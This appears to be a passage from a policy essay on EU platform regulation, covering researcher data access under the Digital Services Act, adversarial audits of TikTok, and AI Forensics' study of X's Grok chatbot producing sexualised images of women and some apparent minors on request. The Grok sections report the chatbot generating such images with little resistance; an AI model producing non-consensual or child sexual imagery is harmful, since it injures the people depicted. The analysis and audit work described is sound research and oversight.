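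By October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaching paragraph 12, so the regulator now agrees with part of Faddoul's assessment. But more than two years passed between X's duty taking effect and the fine, and researchers who needed X's data in the meantime had to find it elsewhere or give up.

### How an adversarial audit works

An adversarial audit avoids these delays because the investigators do not ask the company for access. They create test accounts that are as similar as possible except for one characteristic, such as age or location, and make them behave the same way. Software records what the platform shows each account, and the investigators compare the results. Ideally, they use several accounts per condition, because even identical accounts will not receive exactly the same videos.

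In the Russian study, such comparisons let Faddoul's team rule out the simplest explanation, that TikTok sorted users only by IP address, which indicates where a device is connecting from. The team could not have learned this from an API that works independently of user accounts.

Recording the feed as it appears also preserves posts that later disappear. Bekavac and Mayer's software saved each post when the platform recommended it, along with the data sent to the browser. Records donated by users reflect real behaviour, but Stravato Emes notes that TikTok's exports often contain little more than links and times, and the links stop working once a video is gone.

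In 2025 Faddoul told the deputies about a TikTok test in which break-up videos led to suicidal themes within half an hour. The strength of this result depends on the test's design, but he gave it in one sentence and did not say how many accounts the team had used, how the accounts behaved or how the team had classified the videos. At the viewing speed he had estimated for TikTok, a user would see 180 to 360 videos in half an hour. A few dark videos among 300 would be a much weaker finding than a feed dominated by them.

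The result also needs to be compared with what accounts with no interest in break-ups see. If they saw as much suicidal content, following break-up videos would not be the cause. If the test accounts lingered on every sad video, the result would show what TikTok recommends to users who do that, and such users may be unusual. With suitable controls, test accounts can show that a certain behaviour leads the system to recommend certain content. Real teenagers also search, talk to friends and close the app, so test accounts cannot show how many of them behave this way. Nor can they measure the distress that the content causes.

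Stravato Emes notes that an audit's findings can also change with small differences in account settings, session length and the videos used to start the test, and that platforms keep changing their systems. Solarova and colleagues cite a 2025 study of TikTok audits whose title includes the phrase "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings". An audit is therefore best treated as an observation from a particular date that others should repeat. To measure effects on people, Stravato Emes proposes tracking what volunteers see while asking them for brief, frequent reports of how they feel. In Faddoul's example, this would help researchers distinguish a teenager whose distress the feed had worsened from one who was already distressed and looking for such videos.

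### Objections to outside access

Privacy is the most serious objection to collecting public posts. People may post publicly but expect almost nobody to look. The median YouTube video has 39 views, according to Keller's second article, *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Users may also delete a post after a researcher has copied it. Keller would judge each project by whether its use of the data is necessary and proportionate, as Article 40 already requires. For example, a study of healthcare fraud could scrape a Facebook group for cancer patients but discard identifying details. This seems better than letting a platform close off whole categories of public data in its users' name, though it relies on researchers to make careful judgements and protect what they store. Test accounts reduce the problem because they don't record any real person's viewing history, but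 they still collect real people's posts.

Trade secrets and security matter more for internal data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes meetings in which several platforms resisted sharing data directly. One suggestion was that researchers should propose hypotheses and let the platforms test them. Pierri and colleagues object that industry research tends to favour the industry. They cite a collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 US election. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms, which made its platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. Faddoul raised this integrity problem in 2023. The vetting process offers a safer compromise. The regulator refused Goanta and Iamnitchi partly on security grounds, which suggests that it takes the safeguards seriously.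 An audit of what a platform displays needs even less protection, because it does not use the source code.

Platforms also argue that scraping breaks their terms of service. Keller calls this "absurd" as a defence against paragraph 12, because a company could escape the law by rewriting its own contract. The Commission took a similar view of X's ban. Platforms have a legitimate interest in stopping commercial scrapers, including AI companies that want training data, and they may need a way to identify genuine researchers. But a registration system run by the platform could become another barrier, as X's application process did.

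Researchers still face legal risk even if they win the argument in principle. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for millions of dollars under US contract and anti-hacking laws after the non-profit used scraped data to document hate speech. X has also sued researchers in Ireland over their reporting. Paragraph 12 does not protect research on smaller platforms or on subjects outside the DSA's list of risks.

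### Unpaid work, retaliation and politics

Faddoul told Ströbele Romero in May 2026 that he was sometimes shocked by how much enforcement work falls on civil society. He thinks regulators are short of specialist skills more than staff, and that public institutions are poorly suited to adversarial methods. AI Forensics often starts investigations itself and gives regulators the results. It also does some of the work regulators request for free, but Faddoul said it cannot do this systematically.

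The X case showed him that the work could also be dangerous. The Commission had to give X the case file, and Faddoul said that the US Department of Justice then obtained it and leaked it with his organisation's names unredacted. Press reports identify a different source. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee posted a link to the Commission's decision on 28 January 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision*) and said they had obtained it by subpoena (Salcedo, *EU’s Fine Against X Criticized by House Judiciary Republicans*, 2026). The decision is narrower than the "whole investigative file" Faddoul described, and the released copy had most of X's figures on researcher applications blacked out. The Commission itself published the 181-page decision in May 2026 (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026).

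Faddoul said the Commission gives investigators no help with the legal risks, though he did not directly blame it for the leak. He wants legal protection for investigators, known as a safe harbour, and institutional support when foreign actors attack them. An EU safe harbour could protect researchers if a platform sues them in a European court, but it would not stop a US congressional committee from issuing a subpoena or a company from suing in California. Keeping investigators' names out of case files would help more with harassment, but a company facing a fine has a right to examine the evidence against it, and may need to know who collected it.

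He also said that political leaders weigh DSA decisions against geopolitical concerns, which he called inconsistent with their promises to enforce European law strictly. He thinks platforms and hostile politicians learn from this that pressure works. He sees the same influence in the choice of cases: those about sexual images made without consent, child abuse material and age verification have support across parties and in Washington, while climate disinformation has become a lower priority. The US intervention in X's appeal confirms that the pressure exists, but it is harder to establish whether it has changed the Commission's decisions. The Commission did fine X and is defending the fine, and Faddoul said that AI Forensics is not told what is in the cases it contributes to or when decisions will come. He does not ask for more details, because he thinks not knowing protects his team.

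Faddoul criticises how the EU funds investigations. Much of the available money comes through Horizon, the Union's research programme, which typically supports three-year projects by consortia of ten or more organisations. Investigators cannot predict three years ahead what will need investigating. Age verification, for instance, was not a priority two years before the interview. He wants the EU to use its current budget negotiations to create shorter, more flexible grants that smaller groups can win. Pierri and colleagues describe a related problem for academics, who often need data to win a grant but need a grant to pay for the long process of applying for data. Private foundations currently fill part of the gap. The Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation, for example, funded AI Forensics' contribution to the study of TikTok's API.

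## Generative AI: the Grok investigation and the gap between the two laws

Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that AI Forensics increasingly works on chatbots because "they are becoming the new gatekeepers of online content", a role that recommender systems still largely hold. Unlike a recommender system, a chatbot writes the answer itself and chooses which sources to mention, so its users may never see the alternatives.

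Faddoul did not mention the AI Act in that interview. When Ströbele Romero asked him about laws other than the DSA, he called the DSA "definitely the most important one" and said that many other legal frameworks were relevant to Grok, X's chatbot, without naming any. The detailed argument about how the two laws fit together comes from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief published by his organisation, AI Forensics, with no named author.

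Research on chatbots as gatekeepers is only beginning. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) mention in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted-researcher access to study whether the AI-written answers in Google's search results, called AI Overviews, take readers away from news sites. AI Forensics' best-known chatbot study examined whether Grok would make sexualised images of people on request. Although that study reveals a lot about Grok's safeguards, it provides little evidence about who controls access to information.

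### What the Grok study measured

Grok belongs to xAI, which has the same owner as X. Any X user can prompt it by writing @Grok in a post, and its reply, including any image, is public by default. Requests to undress people in photographs grew during December 2025. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by content.

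Only some of the 50,000 posts asked for an image. Bouchaud sorted them with a language model and found that at least a quarter did, which would be 12,500 or more. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the study's web page, nevertheless calls the posts "requests", and the policy brief describes them as prompts for image generation.

A second AI model, Google's Gemini, labelled 53 per cent of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear, and 81 per cent of those people as women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the check supports a figure of about half but cannot confirm 53 per cent exactly.

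The figure for minors is less certain. Gemini classified 2 per cent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The policy brief describes this group as "under 18", although it includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. The median apparent age of the women depicted was 22.5, so small errors in estimating age could move many images into or out of the group. The 2 per cent also includes people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, or about one in 670 of the whole sample. Some of the children appeared to be under five.

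The study did not measure consent directly. About 95 per cent of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post, and AI Forensics argues from this that people were using the tool against others. But the figure includes replies from users who only asked Grok a question. Bouchaud documented individual cases of abuse but did not estimate how many of the 20,000 images altered a photograph of someone who had not agreed to it. The finding that 83 per cent of requesters appeared male is also limited because it relies on profile pictures and first names, and each method left about seven in ten users unclassified.

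Bouchaud did not claim that the results hold beyond the data collected or explain how the sample related to everything Grok produced that week. The sample might also miss images that users or X had removed before the collection on 2 January. Even with these limits, a system with working safeguards seems unlikely to have produced such a sample, especially since, according to AI Forensics, users needed no tricks to get the images.

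Other sources estimate the total. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, an AI-written summary in its incident database, gives about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 likely depicted minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, also gives 23,000 and links to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, so the two figures probably have the same origin and do not confirm each other. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than "likely".

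By the OECD page's figures, about 0.8 per cent of the sexualised images depicted minors. Bouchaud's 30 images are about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 10,600 in minimal attire. The gap is not surprising, because the definitions and dates differ. Both percentages suggest that images of minors were a small share of a very large number. Bouchaud's sample measures only proportions, so it cannot be used to check the 3 million figure.

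By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. X announced such measures on 15 January, but it had already restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. Verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. The two samples therefore come from different groups of users, who may have asked for different things, particularly once the scandal was in the news. It is unclear how much of the fall came from better safeguards.

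### Where each law stops

AI Forensics found that Grok remained far more permissive on its own website and app than on X. It analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and reported those that seemed to involve minors to the French authorities. The brief does not explain how it chose the conversations, so they cannot show how common such use was, but they do show what Grok could still produce. From this contrast AI Forensics builds its legal argument:

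1. X is a very large platform, so Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require it to assess and reduce the risks of its service, including those that Grok adds to it.
2. Grok's own website and app are separate services, and the DSA's duties for very large platforms did not apply to them.
3. The AI Act applies to xAI wherever people use Grok, but it mostly regulates how a company builds, documents and tests a model. In January 2026 it did not prohibit these images.
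4. The company can therefore restrict a feature on X, where the DSA is strict, and keep it available on Grok.com. AI Forensics calls this "regulatory arbitrage".

The strongest part of the argument is that X had a duty to assess Grok on its own platform. According to AI Forensics, X's risk report named generative AI as a significant source of risk for illegal content, disinformation and fundamental rights, but did not mention Grok. Vergnolle, who is preparing a study of the case, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed the chatbot. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. If platforms can decide which features to assess, even an accurate risk assessment can leave out the main danger.

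The safeguards that X did report were poorly suited to Grok. One was hashing, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive images. This works against people who share old material, but a newly generated image usually has no match. X also labelled misleading synthetic media, but labelling an image as fake does little to help the person it depicts.

The evidence for arbitrage is weaker. xAI had introduced its adult-content mode on Grok.com in August 2025, months before the scandal, so it did not move the feature there to escape the DSA. AI Forensics showed that X tightened the version on its platform while the one on Grok.com stayed open. The company may have been responding to the DSA, but it may also have been responding to bad publicity, which was much worse on X because everyone could see the images. There is also a reason for the law to be stricter on X, where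 an image can reach a large audience at once. That does not justify leaving the website unregulated, because users can make an image there and post it elsewhere.

AI Forensics also sees a problem in how the law assigns blame. The DSA treats a platform as a host, which is not liable for users' posts if it promptly removes illegal content once someone reports it. But Grok makes the content as well as hosting it. Elon Musk said that users who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as those who upload it, and xAI's terms make users responsible for the output.

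AI Forensics draws on its earlier report *Governing AI Search* to distinguish two ways of moderating a chatbot. A company can shape the model's behaviour before release, by choosing its training data and training it further, and can filter requests and outputs while people use it. AI Forensics accepts that no company can prevent every harmful output, since the same request can produce different results. It proposes that regulators judge which safeguards a company chose and how well they work. This standard is workable, and the EU later adopted something close to it.

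The brief contains some legal errors. It cites Article 54 of the AI Act on the designation of models with systemic risk, but that article covers the representatives foreign providers must appoint in the EU. Articles 51 and 52 cover designation, and Article 55 sets the extra duties. The brief also cites the directive on violence against women as "proposed", although the EU adopted it in May 2024. The rule on manipulated sexual images is now in Article 5 of the directive, not Article 7.

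Neither mistake undermines the argument. Annex XIII of the AI Act allows the Commission to consider a model's number of users when deciding whether to designate it, so AI Forensics is right that Grok's reach through X could count. The directive still requires countries to criminalise such an image only if someone makes it accessible to the public, as AI Forensics complained, so someone who makes the image and keeps it may commit no crime under that rule.

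### Testing the proposed remedies

AI Forensics wants the Commission to clarify that a company embedding its model in a very large platform shares responsibility for reducing the risks. This is reasonable for X and xAI, because their common owner can change the model or the platform. It would be harder to apply where a platform licenses a model from an unrelated company. The model's developer may not know how the platform displays the output, and the platform may be unable to retrain the model. Each could also blame the other unless the rules divided the work between them. The Commission can use guidance to explain existing duties, but not to impose new ones on xAI.

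AI Forensics also asked the AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept its commitments under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary rules that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security. AI Forensics points out that this chapter commits signatories to identify risks from illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

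In January the AI Office could have asked xAI questions, but the Commission could not enforce the Act against model providers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and impose fines. The Code is still an indirect basis for a case, because the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. But the chapter of the Code that xAI signed is meant for providers of models with systemic risk, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that those duties do not apply to it.

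The most far-reaching proposal would require the EU to change the law so that all providers of general-purpose models must monitor how people use their models and report abuse, whether or not the model poses a systemic risk. AI Forensics addresses this proposal to the member states, which is odd because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models under the Act.

The proposal also conflicts with privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, and a general duty to look for abuse would require companies to inspect all of it. Article 8 of the DSA forbids governments from imposing general monitoring on hosts and other intermediaries. A chatbot provider may not count as an intermediary, but the reasons for the rule also apply to private conversations. Some providers could not comply because they publish their models for download and cannot see what users do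 with them.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A company can block prohibited images without recording who requested them. Reporting users to an authority is much more intrusive, and mistakes could seriously harm innocent people. The European Union roughly followed the narrower approach in the Digital Omnibus. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list filters and refusal training among the possible safeguards. They mention tracking and reporting misuse only as an option for providers that control access to their systems, and only within privacy law.

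### The Commission's case and the new ban

The Commission opened its DSA investigation on 26 January 2026, three weeks after AI Forensics published the study. French authorities had opened their own investigation on 2 January, before the study appeared, so AI Forensics helped document a scandal that had already begun. Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that his team was also working with regulators in Australia, the UK and California.

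The European Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission the required risk report beforehand. The investigation is close to what AI Forensics had asked for in its brief.

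The Commission also extended an older case about X's recommender system to cover Grok's role in recommendation, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. This part of the case is closer to Faddoul's concern about gatekeepers than the part about images.

More than ten months later, the Commission has not decided the case. On 3 December, Vergnolle treated the outcome as open and argued that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA against child sexual abuse material, which is the most clearly illegal content, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The Commission's order that X preserve its internal documents about Grok expires at the end of December unless officials extend it.

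The AI Act's ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of adults without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. For adults, the ban covers only realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider that never intended such output still breaks the law if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. This condition fits Grok, which xAI did not present as a tool for abuse. For a large company, the fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

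The ban applies to Grok.com and the app as well as to X, so the company can no longer avoid the rule by offering the feature on a different site. This closes the main gap that AI Forensics identified, at least for these images. The AI Office also supervises all three, since xAI and X belong to the same group. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, whereas AI Forensics had written in January that they had no clear path to a remedy. But the ban does not apply to what Grok did before December, so the DSA case remains the Commission's way to hold X responsible for the scandal.

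Many of the images Bouchaud counted would also remain legal under the new rule. The ban on images of adults excludes partly nude pictures in which intimate parts are not visible, and the 53 per cent includes people in swimwear and underwear. AI Forensics had warned against definitions limited to explicit material, because people also use non-explicit images to humiliate women. The EU chose the narrower definition partly to protect freedom of expression and uses such as virtual clothes fitting. Under a wider ban, software would have to distinguish abusive swimwear pictures from innocent ones, which is difficult without knowing whether the person shown agreed. The DSA can still apply to such images on X, as a risk of gender-based violence.

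Early enforcement has been uneven. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites research for Green members of the European Parliament that found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online on the afternoon the ban began. That is too early to judge the law, though the sites had known about it since July. National authorities will have to pursue many of these smaller providers, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so. The Commission is also using the DSA to cut off distribution, and has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep people from finding the apps.

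Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. This criticism is fair for Grok on X, because the Commission already had the power to act in January. It is less convincing for Grok.com and the small nudification sites, which the DSA's strictest duties did not cover.

Those duties can now apply to some standalone chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because its search function alone had 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI must comply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued for this since 2023, note that it is unclear how far the duties extend to chats that do not search the web.

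Grok.com may be too small for the same treatment. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users in late 2025. If that is the worldwide total, more than half of them would have to be in the EU to reach the 45 million threshold. A chatbot below the threshold can still cause serious harm, and the nudification ban covers only one kind of harm. For disinformation or bad advice about elections, the legal difference between Grok on X and Grok on its own site largely remains.

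Outside investigators can also get less data about a private chatbot. Bouchaud could collect 20,000 images because Grok had posted them in public. On Grok.com, most conversations are visible only to the user and the company, and the AI Act gives researchers no right to data about them. Investigators can send their own requests, but as with test accounts on TikTok, the results cannot show how many real users do the same. Testing whether a chatbot will produce child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. The Digital Omnibus allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law provides a defence, so an organisation like AI Forensics would have to check each country's law before testing.
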